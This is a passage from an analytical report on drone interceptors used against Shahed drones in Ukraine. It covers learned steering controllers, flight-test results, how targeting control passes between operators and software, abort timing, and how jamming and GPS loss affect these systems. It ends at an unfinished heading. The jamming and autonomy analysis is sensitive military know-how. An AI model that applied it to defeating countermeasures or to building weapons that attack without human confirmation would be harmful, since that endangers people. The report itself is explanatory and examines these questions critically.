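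Liu and colleagues based their steering rule on a compromise made by expert FPV pilots, who keep a target near the centre of the picture from left to right but let it move far up or down. Liu's team calculated that an earlier rule, which kept the target inside a narrow cone, could reduce the aircraft's available thrust by up to half in many of the directions it needed most.

### A learned controller in simulation

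Van Hamersveld and colleagues at Delft University of Technology replaced the steering rule with a neural network. The network received the filter's estimates and data on the aircraft's own motion, and directly set the throttle and control surfaces of a small fixed-wing interceptor. It learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which it gained points for approaching the target, keeping it in view and flying smoothly. The exercises became harder as it improved. The university and a company, Dremian BV, funded the work, and Dremian supplied the detector.

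For comparison, the researchers also programmed pure pursuit and proportional navigation. All three methods used the same simulated camera and filter, with noise, delay and missed detections. The researchers counted an interception as successful if the aircraft came within 3 metres of the target.

The direction of approach affected success the most. The learned controller succeeded in 83.3 percent of tail chases, 47.2 percent of approaches at 45 degrees and 57.6 percent of head-on approaches. Pure pursuit succeeded in only 29.2 percent at 45 degrees and 34.0 percent head-on. Proportional navigation was the least sensitive to direction and did slightly better than the learned controller at 45 degrees. The learned controller was trained mainly on targets flying away from it, which may explain part of its lower success rate in the other approaches. Each figure comes from 144 simulated flights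 and has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the difference between 45 degrees and head-on may be due to chance.

Against manoeuvring targets, the learned controller succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for pure pursuit and 54 percent for proportional navigation. It did worse than pure pursuit against a target flying straight at 20 metres a second, succeeding 70.2 percent of the time compared with 91.8 percent, partly because it had been trained on slower targets.

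These results do not show that learned steering is better in general. The researchers tuned the two older methods by hand and never flew them, and proportional navigation had to work without the closing speed and pivoting seeker it normally relies on. Detection and field of view also seem to have mattered at least as much as the steering method. All three methods improved with a simulated camera that had perfect detection and a 180-degree view, and in the hardest exercises, proportional navigation with that camera slightly outperformed the learned controller with the realistic one.

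The training simulator also contained an error that made turning roughly twice as hard as in reality. The researchers discovered it only after the flights and corrected the simulator for the comparisons, but kept the same network. The network had still worked on the real aircraft, though one trained without the error might have done better.

### Flight tests

van Hamersveld and colleagues first tested the steering without the detector. Software calculated where an imaginary aircraft would appear in the camera image and sent the filter a box at that spot. The interceptor flew through a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts. It then made eight attempts against a virtual target moving at 8 metres a second, and came within 3 metres in four of them, once as close as 0.3 metres. Two attempts missed by 5.6 and 7.3 metres. In the other two, the interceptor turned away from the target,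 probably because the filter's distance estimate had gone far beyond anything in the training. Since the boxes came from a calculation, these flights involved no missed or false detections.

The real target was another small fixed-wing aircraft, flying at about 90 metres while its operator tried to dodge. The interceptor also relied on people, who aimed it by hand, waited for a detection to appear on the video, switched on the controller, and took over again to prevent a collision.

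The researchers count three of the six attempts as successful, though in each the interceptor came close to the target without hitting it. The exact distances are unknown because the target's flight log was corrupted. Measurements from the onboard pictures put the aircraft about 3, 6 and 8 metres apart, although they probably came closer in the last two cases. Only the first measurement is near the 3-metre limit from the simulations.

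In one failure, the detector picked out a bird or another aircraft, and the human operators mistook it for the target drone and switched on the controller. The interceptor then chased it normally. Six seconds into the pursuit, the detector had found nothing for 3.7 seconds, but the interceptor was still following the filter's estimate.

The researchers see this persistence as an advantage, because an interceptor that keeps flying through a long gap in detections may find a real target again. But it follows the wrong object just as persistently, because the controller could not tell the two apart. Its training had included missed detections but no false ones. The filter also ignored the detector's confidence score once it passed a minimum, so a doubtful detection could count as much as a clear one.

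Reacquisition can be uncertain even when an attempt succeeds. In another attempt, one of the three successes, the estimated distance began at 12 metres, rose to 54 and ended at 4. The researchers suspect that the seeker locked on to one or more false objects before it found the real aircraft. The seeker had also gone 1.7 seconds without a detection. If a target turns with an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared (an assumed value) while the filter predicts a straight path, the target will be about 7 metres from its predicted position after 1.7 seconds and 34 metres from it after 3.7. A longer gap therefore widens the area in which the seeker could mistake another object for the target.

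Liu and colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing tested an interceptor, a quadcopter with an added wing, that had to touch a balloon hanging from another quadcopter. The interceptor succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts while the towing aircraft hovered. When the towing aircraft tried to escape, the interceptor hit 7 of 8 balloons from 30 to 50 metres, 6 of 8 from 50 to 70 metres and 3 of 5 from farther away. The total is 16 of 21, or 76 percent, although the study's summary gives 71 percent. The longest successful interception covered 138 metres. An earlier steering method from the same university had hit 4 of 8 balloons from 30 to 50 metres and 2 of 8 from 50 to 70 metres.

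The balloon swung unpredictably in the wind, which made it hard to hit. But it was probably easier to recognise than a drone, and the detector did not have to distinguish it from other aircraft during the test.

In October 2026, Hong and colleagues, from the same university, published a different approach for ordinary quadcopters. Their controller repeatedly predicts the next half second of flight and finds the best balance between closing in on the target and keeping it in view. In 30 simulated trials, it hit the target 26 times. Liu and colleagues' steering rule, which they had designed for a winged aircraft, hit it 19 times in the same trials. A simpler method closed in fastest on average but succeeded only twice and often lost sight of the target. The new controller's four failures coincided with sudden sideways turns by the target.

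The simulation supplied the target's true position and movement, which a single camera cannot do. In outdoor flights, the controller had only the direction to the target and treated the target as stationary. The drone approached a nearly stationary object 30 centimetres wide from about 150 metres, and pursued a similar one towed by another quadcopter. These flights show that the system can work, but the study gives no success rate for them.

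All three flight studies used much slower targets than a Shahed:

| Case | Target speed | Interceptor speed |
|---|---|---|
| Lange's example with a Shahed | 51 m/s | 83 m/s |
| van Hamersveld and colleagues, real aircraft | about 15 m/s | up to about 40 m/s |
| Liu and colleagues, towed balloon | 6–8 m/s | up to 10.8 m/s |
| Hong and colleagues, towed object | about 5 m/s | about 14 m/s |

The Delft interceptor could not have caught a cruising Shahed from behind, so it would have needed one of the approaches it handled worst in simulation. At a military closing speed of 135 metres a second, a head-on interceptor would cover the Beihang distances of 138 and 150 metres in just over a second. None of the three studies reports flights at night or in cloud, the conditions that Ukrainian pilots find hardest.

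### Following, recognising and telling friend from foe

An interceptor follows a target by finding the same object in each new picture, and it can do this whether the object is a drone, a balloon or a bird. Recognising the object's type means deciding that it is, for example, a Shahed rather than a light aircraft. Telling friend from foe means deciding which side it belongs to, which may not be clear from its appearance.

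*Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy* (2026) similarly distinguishes a target's type from its identity. A camera can often determine the type at close range in good light, but establishing identity usually requires other information. *HSCP* (2025) describes how receivers can tell apart two drones of the same model by tiny imperfections in their radio transmitters. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) explains that civil authorities use Remote ID, a system in which a drone broadcasts its identification number. Both methods fail if the drone transmits nothing, and an enemy has no reason to broadcast a drone's real number.

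The collection by Liang and colleagues includes three drones of the same DJI model, each with its own label. The annotators took those labels from the flight logs, which recorded which drone was flying. An army also needs similar records, such as where a radar track began and which friendly aircraft are in the area.

A drone's shape can sometimes help show whether it is hostile. A Shahed's outline is good evidence as long as the defending side flies nothing similar. Shape is much less useful with small quadcopters, because both armies in Ukraine use the same commercial models. A seeker that recognises drones in general might also lock on to a neighbouring crew's interceptor.

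The flight studies mainly tested whether an interceptor could follow a target. They also involved recognition, since a detector had to find the target, but none measured how often it confused one kind of aircraft with another. They did not test whether the system could tell friend from foe. People had chosen the target beforehand, and the controller had no information about whose it was. Six attempts, one of them with the wrong object, are too few to estimate an error rate. The error does show that a human check can fail along with the software, because the operators had looked at the detection on the video before they switched the controller on.

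## How control passes from the pilot to the machine and back

The Delft tests included a hand-over of steering from a pilot to software. Military interceptors make this hand-over at different points in the flight, and with some, the pilot still does part of the work afterwards. The table sorts these arrangements into four control modes.

| | 1. Piloted to impact | 2. Locked by the operator | 3. Assigned by the operator | 4. Selected by the machine |
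|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target? | Operator or command post | Operator or command post | Operator, on a radar or map display | Software |
| Who confirms what it is? | Pilot, on video | Operator, on video | Software, on arrival | Software |
| Who steers at the end? | Pilot | Software, though the pilot may keep the throttle | Software | Software |
| Who triggers the explosion? | Pilot, or contact with the target | Pilot, contact or software | Contact or software | Contact or software |
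| Who can abort? | Pilot, while the link works | Operator, if the link works and the design allows it | Operator, if the link works and the design allows it | A supervisor, if there is one and the link works |
| Example | Sting | LITAVR, Zirka | MaXon's interceptor | None publicly known in service |

A mode describes a single attack, and one aircraft may be capable of several modes. AeroStrike, from the British company Drone Defence, for example, can intercept automatically or under a pilot's control, according to Butterworth-Hayes.

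In the simplest arrangement, used by Sting, a pilot in goggles flies the drone into the target and sets off the charge by hand (DroneXL, 2026). Software can also help a pilot without taking over. Butterworth-Hayes's survey lists the Zerov-8 as an autonomous interceptor, but its developer says the software only finds, highlights and tracks the target, while the pilot chooses the direction of approach.

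### Locked by the operator

The Ukrainian company F-Drones has put terminal homing on every LITAVR it has built since March 2026. *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* (2026), on the news site Censor.NET, describes the sequence. The software highlights a possible target, usually from up to 2 kilometres away, depending on the weather. The operator confirms the target by eye and presses "Intercept", which hands the steering to the software. The pilot can still control the thrust and set off the charge. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a smaller role, in which the pilot controls only the speed.

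A pilot who doesn't trigger the charge may not prevent an explosion, because a LITAVR can also explode on contact. The throttle may be a better safeguard in a chase, where the pilot can slow the interceptor and let the target fly away. It is less help head-on, because a Shahed would still approach at 51 metres a second even if the interceptor stopped in mid-air. Neither account says whether the pilot can still make the charge safe after "Intercept".

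On Zirka, from the Ukrainian company NOCTIS, software also looks for the target first. It can detect one up to 1 kilometre away, according to Militarnyi's *Upgraded ZIRKA Interceptor Drone Destroys Geran-5 at 400 km/h* (2026), and then prompts the operator to confirm the lock-on. After that, the software calculates the target's position dozens of times a second and corrects the course, while the pilot adjusts only the closing speed. 24 Канал's *ZIRKA показала автоматизоване перехоплення швидкісного БпЛА* (2026) reports that the developers want the result to depend less on a pilot's experience and tiredness. They plan a second version that would fly to the search area by itself and set off its charge automatically near the target, leaving the operator mainly to confirm the lock-on.

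SkyFall splits the handover into two commands. In the test that DroneXL describes, the pilot flew a P1-SUN until the replica Shahed was clear on the screen, ordered the software to follow it, and let go of the sticks. The interceptor then steered itself, but the pilot still had to press a button to order the strike. This lets the pilot check that the software is following the right object before committing to an attack.

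Octopus probably belongs in this mode too. Watling writes for RUSI that the drone uses image recognition to guide itself to the target in the final phase, which makes a hit significantly more likely. He does not say who orders the lock-on, but TAF Industries, which makes a model called the Octopus 100, describes a system in which the operator orders it by pressing a button.

The American-backed Merops also homes in on its target by itself once a pilot has brought it within sight of the target. Ukraine had used it for more than 18 months before American, Polish and Romanian troops trained with it in November 2025, according to Rozouvan's *Project Eagle's Merops C-UAS used in Ukraine for over 18 months* (2025).

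### Assigned by the operator

On 8 June 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that an interceptor had destroyed a Shahed in the Kharkiv region with 95 percent of the process automated. The ministry did not name the manufacturer. Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026) identifies it as MaXon, relying on Defender Media's interview with the company's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev.

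The operator presses a button to launch the interceptor, which climbs to a set height and waits. The operator then selects a target on a display of radar data and presses "Start". The interceptor flies there on autopilot, although the operator can choose its speed and method of approach. Near the target, software from an unnamed Dutch company finds the Shahed in the camera image and steers to impact. Many Ukrainian developers have automated this last stage. A sergeant in an anti-drone platoon told Defender Media that the harder problem is getting the interceptor into a position where its homing can work.

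Published counts of the operator's actions differ. Fedorov speaks of one click in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), while DroneXL reports two buttons. In February, Tech.eu's *MaXon Systems secures funding to build autonomous air defence* (2026) had listed three actions: launch, target selection and confirmation of the engagement. These could all describe the same three-action procedure, if the click selects the target and the two buttons are the launch button and "Start". The operator would then confirm the attack before the interceptor sets off towards the target and give no second confirmation near it. That would fit the ministry's account better than it fits DroneXL's mention of a final strike order.

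### What "95% automated" counts

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence applies the 95 percent figure to the full cycle from launch to the destruction of the Shahed, but does not explain whether it measured steps, time or something else. If an interception had 20 steps and a person performed one, software would perform 95 percent of them. An interceptor flying 25 kilometres at 225 km/h would be in the air for 400 seconds. If its operator spent 20 of those seconds choosing a target, the other 95 percent of the flight would be automatic. In both hypothetical cases, a person would still make the decision to attack.

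A cycle that begins at launch also leaves out detecting the target by radar and establishing that the track is hostile. The figure does not measure how often the system hits its target.

Defence Blog gives a second figure, "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions", with pilots making only minor corrections. This could mean that at least nine in ten interceptions ran without a pilot, or that software did at least nine-tenths of the work in each. A share between 90 and 95 percent is only possible with ten or more interceptions. Solntsev spoke of several confirmed kills, which suggests fewer than ten, although the test may have included failed attempts. The second reading therefore seems more likely. The corrections also show that pilots could still influence the flight.

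Some coverage omitted the 5 percent of control that remains with humans. Udinmwen (2026) is headlined *Ukraine's interceptor identifies and strikes Shaheds with no human control*, but the article's summary mentions 5 percent human control. The 95 percent automation figure is also easy to confuse with the 95 percent hit rate that DroneXL reports for Merops.

### Confirming after the software has locked on

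In July 2026, F-Drones presented a version of LITAVR that flies the whole interception without a pilot. The operator presses "Start", and the interceptor takes off, uses radar coordinates to catch up with the target, and locks on. According to LB.ua's *F-Drones unveils what it says is world's first fully autonomous quadcopter interceptor* (2026), the interceptor then slows down several hundred metres from the target and follows it until the operator presses "Intercept". Combat trials had not yet begun.

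This combines a target assigned from radar data with a human confirmation close to the target. It also removes much of the time pressure, because the distance to the target stays the same while the interceptor matches its speed, and the operator can take as long as the battery allows. But the interceptor has to be fast enough to keep up. Published top speeds for LITAVR range from 300 to 350 km/h, so it could not follow a Geran-4 flying at 400 km/h.

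The operator of BLAZE, made by the Latvian company Origin Robotics, also confirms the attack late, only after radar has guided the interceptor towards the target and its cameras and software have identified the target and locked on (Haywood, 2025, *DSEI 2025*). The system can launch an interceptor automatically when its sensors identify a hostile drone (Reardon, 2025, *DSEI 2025*). Origin's chief executive, Agris Kipurs, told Janes that the software offers the operator a choice of targets.

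BLAZE's operator therefore decides whether to strike after the interceptor has found the target, while MaXon's operator seems to decide before the interceptor sets off. Latvia, Belgium and Estonia began receiving BLAZE in January 2026, according to *Estonia, Latvia, and Belgium Take Delivery of BLAZE Interceptor Drones* (2026) from LIAA, Latvia's investment agency. All three were still evaluating the system at the time.

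### Selected by the machine

None of these makers describes an interceptor in service that chooses and attacks a target without a human order, though a secret or little-publicised one may exist. Makers also use terms such as "autonomous" for systems that wait for a human order, so the terms alone don't show whether a drone can attack without one. The French GOBI, for example, recognises and tracks targets without outside input, but its maker says a human remains in the loop.

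Butterworth-Hayes writes that Bagnet, from the Ukrainian company Tenebris, launches automatically, flies until it can see its target and rams it, without relying on GPS or radio. Bagnet is harder to classify because Butterworth-Hayes does not specify whether a person assigns the target before launch (mode 3) or the software chooses it (mode 4).

Of the publicly described systems, Airbus's Bird of Prey comes closest to mode 4. It is a reusable drone that fires small missiles instead of ramming its target. In a demonstration in northern Germany in March 2026, it searched for, detected, classified and fired at a medium-sized attack drone. According to Airbus (2026), the aircraft attacks only if an operator gives permission, but in an alternative setting it attacks unless the operator intervenes. In that setting, the attack would also go ahead if the operator were distracted.

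Airbus does not say which setting it used in the demonstration, how long the operator has to object, or what happens if the link fails during that time. It planned further trials in 2026.

### How long an operator has to abort

A LITAVR operator who presses "Intercept" 2 kilometres from the target may have between little more than ten seconds and about a minute to stop the attack, depending on the closing speed. The table uses the closing speeds from the earlier comparison of piloted approaches and adds the times from 1 kilometre, Zirka's maximum detection range.

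| Approach | Closing speed | Time from 2 km to impact | Time from 1 km to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km/h interceptor behind a 185 km/h Shahed | 32 m/s | 63 s | 31 s |
| Same aircraft, head-on | 135 m/s | 15 s | 7 s |
| 250 km/h interceptor, head-on to a 400 km/h Geran-4 | 181 m/s | 11 s | 6 s |

The operator has to act before the end of these periods, because the interceptor needs time to turn away. If it can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, it takes one second to move 5 metres off course. The decision and the link are assumed earlier to take another 1.2 seconds, so the operator must notice the problem at least 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment the interceptor is about 70 metres from the target in the chase, 300 metres in the head-on approach to the Shahed, and 400 metres in the head-on approach to the Geran-4.

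For much of the time before that, the operator may not be able to identify the target. A Shahed, with a wingspan of about 2.5 metres, would be one or two pixels wide at 2 kilometres and about 9 pixels wide at 300 metres on the camera that the Delft researchers used. LITAVR's camera may magnify more. But if an operator could tell a Shahed from a light aircraft only within 300 metres, they would have about 7 seconds to notice a mistake and stop the attack in the chase, and almost no time in the head-on approaches.

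MaXon's operator has more time, since the order can come minutes before impact. UNITED24 Media reports that the operator can cancel the attack at any moment. It is less clear what the operator can see during those minutes, because accounts of the system mention a radar display but not whether the interceptor also sends back video. Without video, the operator could still cancel if the command post discovered that the track was friendly, but could not see whether the object in front of the camera looked wrong.

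### When the target disappears or changes

According to FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, traditional "pixel lock" homing systems stay on a direct course until they hit the target or lose track of it, and have limited ability to recover if they lose it. FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, is promoting a more elaborate approach that can reassess an attack.

Ukraine's defence ministry also calls LITAVR's homing "Pixel Lock". The ministry does not say whether a LITAVR that loses its target after "Intercept" continues towards the last predicted position, searches again, or returns the steering to the pilot. Published accounts of Zirka and Octopus also omit this detail.

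MaxOn's interceptor has enough energy to chase one target, break off and chase a second. It is unclear from Solntsev's published remarks whether the operator or the software selects the second target. If the operator selects it, the interceptor stays in mode 3. If the software selects it by itself, the second attack is in mode 4, even though a person chose the first target.

A similar change can happen by accident during reacquisition, when the seeker finds a target again after losing it. If an operator confirms one drone, the seeker loses it, and the software locks on to another nearby, the interceptor is attacking a drone that the operator did not confirm. Requiring a new confirmation after every lost track could prevent this. None of the accounts of LITAVR, Zirka, Octopus or MaXon's interceptor states whether the system requires one.

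When MaXon's software first locks on, it can choose the wrong aircraft, because the operator has selected only a radar track and another aircraft may be close to it. Software that looks for a Shahed's features, as Zirka's does, should be less likely to choose a friendly quadcopter, but it could still choose a different Shahed from the one the operator selected. That would be a much less serious mistake, though two interceptors might attack the same Shahed while another got through. The published trials of MaXon's system involved single targets, according to razomua.media's *One Click—and the Drone Flies Itself*, so they offer little evidence about how it performs when several aircraft are close together.

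### When the link fails

Designers have made opposite choices about how an interceptor should respond to a lost control link. Haywood reports that BLAZE starts a self-destruct procedure if communication fails, the system malfunctions, or the interceptor leaves its permitted area. Reardon lists self-destruction among the operator's options, along with attacking and returning to base. An operator cannot send a command over a failed link, so Haywood's description of an automatic response is more plausible in that case.

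The Wikipedia article *Merops (weapon)* says that a human can control Merops, or it can home in by itself using thermal, radio-frequency or radar sensors when radio and satellite links are unavailable.

LITAVR probably also continues its attack if the link fails, at least after lock-on. Defender Media writes that LITAVR's homing works in essentially the same way as on ordinary FPV drones. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* explains that those drones can continue an attack after their signal has degraded. If the link fails before the pilot has brought the drone close enough, however, the attack may fail. Neither F-Drones nor the defence ministry states what LITAVR does in either case.

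MaXon has not disclosed what its interceptor does if it loses its link to the operator. If it continued the attack, it would be harder to stop by jamming, but the operator could no longer cancel the strike. Self-destructing would prevent an attack that nobody could cancel, but would let the target escape. The choice also depends on when the link fails, because an interceptor that loses contact two seconds before hitting a confirmed Shahed poses a different risk from one that still has 20 kilometres to fly and a target to identify.

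### When the pilot takes over or the interceptor misses

A pilot may want the controls back to stop the attack or to rescue an interception when the homing is going wrong. Unmanned Airspace's *Origin Robotics develops autonomous C-UAS for fast-moving threats* says BLAZE's "wave-off" command, which stops the attack, makes the interceptor either return or destroy itself. Rescuing an interception is harder, because the pilot has to find the target on the screen, work out how the aircraft is moving and start steering, all within a few seconds in a head-on approach.

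The minor corrections in MaXon's test show that some manual control was possible, but not whether a pilot could take over completely. On LITAVR and Zirka, the pilot still controls the speed after lock-on. Their makers do not say whether moving the sticks also cancels the homing. If it does, an accidental movement could spoil an interception, but if it does not, a pilot who sees the interceptor following a bird needs another way to stop it.

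An interceptor that misses may be worth recovering. Merops can come down by parachute for reuse. The Interceptor MR, from the company MARSS, can land if its crew aborts the mission, according to Janes. It also carries a parachute, which it needs if it loses even one propeller. A BLAZE can return on command. F-Drones does not say whether a pilot can still fly a LITAVR back after it has started homing and missed its target.

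Makers also say little about whether an interceptor tries again by itself. After a head-on miss, a 300 km/h interceptor that kept its speed and turned at 10 metres per second squared would need about 26 seconds to reverse direction. By then, a Shahed flying at 185 km/h would be about 1.3 kilometres further along its route, and the interceptor would need at least another 42 seconds to catch up. The Shahed would also be beyond the 1-kilometre range at which Zirka's software can detect a target, so a pilot or radar would first have to guide the interceptor back towards it. A multicopter could brake and turn more tightly, but would then have to regain its speed.

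## How jamming and the loss of GPS affect the choice

An interceptor may rely on satellite navigation, its control link and ground radar data on the way to its target. Reports of "jamming" can refer to the loss of any of these.

A drone can lose one signal and keep the others. In Ukrinform's *Over 50% of Russian aerial targets neutralized by EW systems*, Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces, lists control channels, navigation and video as separate jamming targets. The effects also depend on which signal is jammed. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, describes one study in which GPS jamming made drones drift and disabled their automatic return, and another in which video jamming left the operator unable to steer a drone that was out of sight.

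The four control modes need these signals at different stages:

| Control mode | Satellite navigation | Control link | Ground radar feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Piloted to impact | Useful in mid-course, but a navigator can replace it | Needed until impact | Needed until the pilot sees the target |
| 2. Locked by the operator | Useful in mid-course, but a navigator can replace it | Needed until lock-on, then for an abort | Needed until the operator sees the target |
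| 3. Assigned by the operator | This or a substitute needed in mid-course | Needed for the order and for updates on the target, then for an abort | Needed until the seeker finds the target |
| 4. Selected by the machine | This or a substitute needed to reach the search area | Needed only for supervision and an abort | Needed unless the aircraft can search by itself |

Terminal homing removes the need for the control link only at the end of the flight. Before that, even an interceptor on autopilot needs updates on its target's position. A Shahed flying at 185 km/h covers about 3.1 kilometres in a minute. If it turns 30 degrees just after the last update, a minute later it will be 1.6 kilometres from its predicted position, probably too far for the seeker to find it.

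Radar matters in nearly every mode, which makes it an attractive target for jamming. In May 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on defence technology, suspected that some Shaheds carried one jammer against interceptors and another against radars, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's official reveals how Russia learned to jam interceptor drones* (2026). He stressed that this was unconfirmed, but officials have since confirmed the jammers against interceptors.

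### Why a link fails near a jammer

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. Whether a jammer drowns a signal depends largely on the ratio between the two at the receiver:

J/S = (Pj/Ps) × (ds/dj)²

*J* and *S* are the powers received from the jammer and from the wanted transmitter. *Pj* and *Ps* are the powers they transmit, and *dj* and *ds* are their distances from the receiver. Suppose an interceptor is 10 kilometres from the operator's transmitter and 1 kilometre from an equally powerful jammer. The jammer is ten times nearer, so its signal arrives 100 times stronger. To match it by power alone, the operator would need a transmitter 100 times as powerful.

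The formula leaves out obstacles, the shape of the antennas and the ability of some radios to pick out a signal weaker than the noise. But it explains why *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) gives the distance between transmitter and receiver as much weight as the strength of the jammer. If the transmitter and receiver move close enough together, the wanted signal becomes as strong as the jamming, which engineers call "burn through". This becomes less likely as an interceptor flies away from its operator.

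Commands and video can fail separately because their receivers are in different places. The drone receives the commands, so a jammer near the drone threatens them most. The ground station receives the video, so the threat to video depends on how close the jammer is to the station. A pilot may therefore still see the target but be unable to steer, or be able to steer but have no video.

Euromaidan Press describes footage that seems to show the first of these failures in a Ukrainian drone attacking a ground target. Messages on the screen repeatedly say that the drone has lost its signal. Russian forces had intercepted the video and could read those messages, so the drone was evidently still sending a picture while commands were not reaching it.

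Where the interceptor flies also affects who can jam it. A Ukrainian specialist with the call sign Monkey says in Ukrinform's *Electronic Warfare* that Russian ground systems can suppress communications within 60 to 80 kilometres. That range covers many crews hunting reconnaissance drones near the front, but few of those waiting for Shaheds deep inside Ukraine. For crews that far back, the more likely sources of interference are the Shahed itself and Ukraine's own jammers. Monkey says neighbouring units have to agree on who suppresses which frequency, because Ukrainian drones are in the air too.

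### Losing the link without a jammer

Hills, trees and the curve of the Earth can also break a link. Over flat ground, an antenna 5 metres high has a clear line to a drone flying at 4,000 metres up to about 270 kilometres away. If the drone descends to 50 metres, that distance falls to about 38 kilometres. Trees usually block the link at shorter distances than the Earth's curve does. A row of 20-metre trees standing 200 metres from the same antenna blocks the direct path to anything below about 750 metres at a distance of 10 kilometres. Radio waves bend a little around obstacles, so the video may break up before it disappears.

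The same geometry hides low targets from radar. Watling writes for RUSI that intercepting targets at low level is much more complicated than at high altitude, partly because the supporting radars are poorly connected. A Shahed that descends can therefore weaken the radar feed, and the control link of any interceptor that follows it down, without transmitting anything.

A crew can raise its antenna or move to a hill. It can also keep the interceptor high for as long as possible and attack from above, but then the pilot or the seeker has to find the target against the ground.

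### Getting there without GPS

Losing satellite navigation affects an interceptor less than a Shahed because the interceptor flies a much shorter distance. A jammed Shahed stops correcting its course, and the wind can push it as much as 5 kilometres off for every 100 kilometres flown, Kyiv Post reports. At that rate, an interceptor would be 1.25 kilometres off after flying 25 kilometres. That is about twice the 600 metres at which the interceptor camera mentioned earlier can recognise a target, so the interceptor still needs a substitute for satellite navigation.

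*Inertial sensors* measure the aircraft's acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds these up to estimate how far it has travelled and in which direction. Jamming cannot affect them, but small errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared (an assumed value, about a thousandth of gravity) puts the estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and by 800 metres after 400 seconds, the duration of the 25-kilometre flight in the earlier example. Inertial navigation is therefore good for short flights and for bridging gaps in other navigation. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says LITAVR has its own navigation that works without GPS, but gives no figure for its accuracy.

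A compass can limit the error in direction, but it does not give a position. Russia has begun to fit Gerans with magnetometers, which measure the Earth's magnetic field, according to *Ukraine finds Russia’s Geran drones fitted with a compass* (Katola, 2026).

In *visual navigation*, software works out the aircraft's position by comparing the camera's picture of the ground with stored images. Some Gerans now do this with Google map imagery, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). The method works only when the camera can see recognisable ground, so cloud would stop it, and darkness or fresh snow would make it harder. An interceptor that needs its camera to search the sky for a target would also have to point it at the ground, or carry a second camera.

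*Guidance from ground radar* suits interceptors best, because the radar is already following the target. If the same radar also tracks the interceptor, some of its errors cancel out. A radar that places everything 300 metres too far north does so for both aircraft, and the interceptor still arrives in the right place. But the corrections have to reach the interceptor by radio, so replacing GPS in this way makes the control link more important. Watling notes that some of Octopus's competitors rely on guidance from the ground throughout an engagement, so a jammer that cuts their link ends the attack.

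Designers can also protect the satellite signal instead of replacing it. Russia chose this for the Geran, using antennas with several elements that together can suppress interference from particular directions. *From Shahed to Geran*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the increase from four elements in the early drones to 16 during 2025. A four-element antenna can resist three sources of interference, and an eight-element antenna can resist seven. A Ukrainian Air Force official nevertheless claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks. Such an antenna is harder to justify on an interceptor that may cost under $2,000 and fly for 15 minutes.

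Ukraine's own jamming gives its interceptor makers a reason to do without GPS. Beskrestnov says in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* that Kyiv has an electronic-warfare "dome" that stops Shaheds from attacking by satellite navigation. An interceptor that used the same signals would presumably lose them there too.

### Keeping the pilot connected

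Raising transmitter power helps against jamming, but the interceptor's battery limits how far this can go. The ground station can draw on a generator, while the interceptor's video transmitter and propellers share one battery. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which covers small civil drones, also identifies the battery as the constraint on raising power.

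The survey rates spread-spectrum radio as highly suitable for small drones. It spreads the signal over many frequencies, or over a code that only the intended receiver knows, so a jammer has to spread its power as well. In the earlier example, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger than the link's. If the link hops between 50 channels and the jammer has to cover all of them, the jamming in any one channel is only twice as strong as the signal. Commands are easier to protect this way than video because they contain far less data, which leaves more room for spreading. According to the survey, the results of anti-jamming studies are difficult to compare because the studies assume such different jammers and conditions.

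Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor, says the crew can also switch the drone's digital video system between independent communication channels during flight (Levytska, 2026, *Dyki Shershni video shows Sting interceptor drone being controlled from 2,000 km*). No test of this against a jammer has been published.

Relays shorten the distance the signal has to travel. Russia has fitted Gerans with mesh radios, which pass a signal from drone to drone and find another route if one drone drops out. CSIS notes that this works only with enough drones nearby. Some Gerans fly in circles just to pass signals on. Few interceptors are in the air at once, and their batteries last minutes, so their relays would more likely be ground stations or separate aircraft.

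Piloting an interceptor over the internet protects the pilot from strikes but does less against jamming, because the signal still has to cross the last stretch by radio. In Wild Hornets' system, that radio signal probably comes from a ground station, according to UNN's *Ukraine demonstrated combat drone control at 2000 km*. A jammer near the interceptor affects this link in the same way whether the pilot sits beside the station or in another country. Fedorov's announcement, reported in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian pilots now down Shaheds thousands of kilometers away* (2026), presents distance as protection from both strikes and electronic warfare, but the benefit against jamming is that a pilot can connect to whichever station has the best position.

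A fibre-optic cable can replace the drone's radio link. The cable unwinds from a spool on the drone, as the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* explains. It is immune to jamming, and the video stays clear when the drone is behind a hill. Most such drones reach 10 to 25 kilometres, and the newest Russian ones reach 50, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Fields Jam-Resistant 50km Fiber-Optic Drones*.

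But cables sometimes break without any enemy action. A Russian manufacturer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024) boasted of only one or two breaks in ten launches, which would still mean losing 10 to 20 percent of the drones. Those drones attack ground targets and fly more slowly than interceptors. At 300 km/h, an interceptor would have to unwind more than 80 metres of cable a second while carrying the spool and perhaps turning sharply after its target. Cable looks more practical for hunting a slow reconnaissance drone near the front than for catching a Geran.

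### The jammer on the Geran

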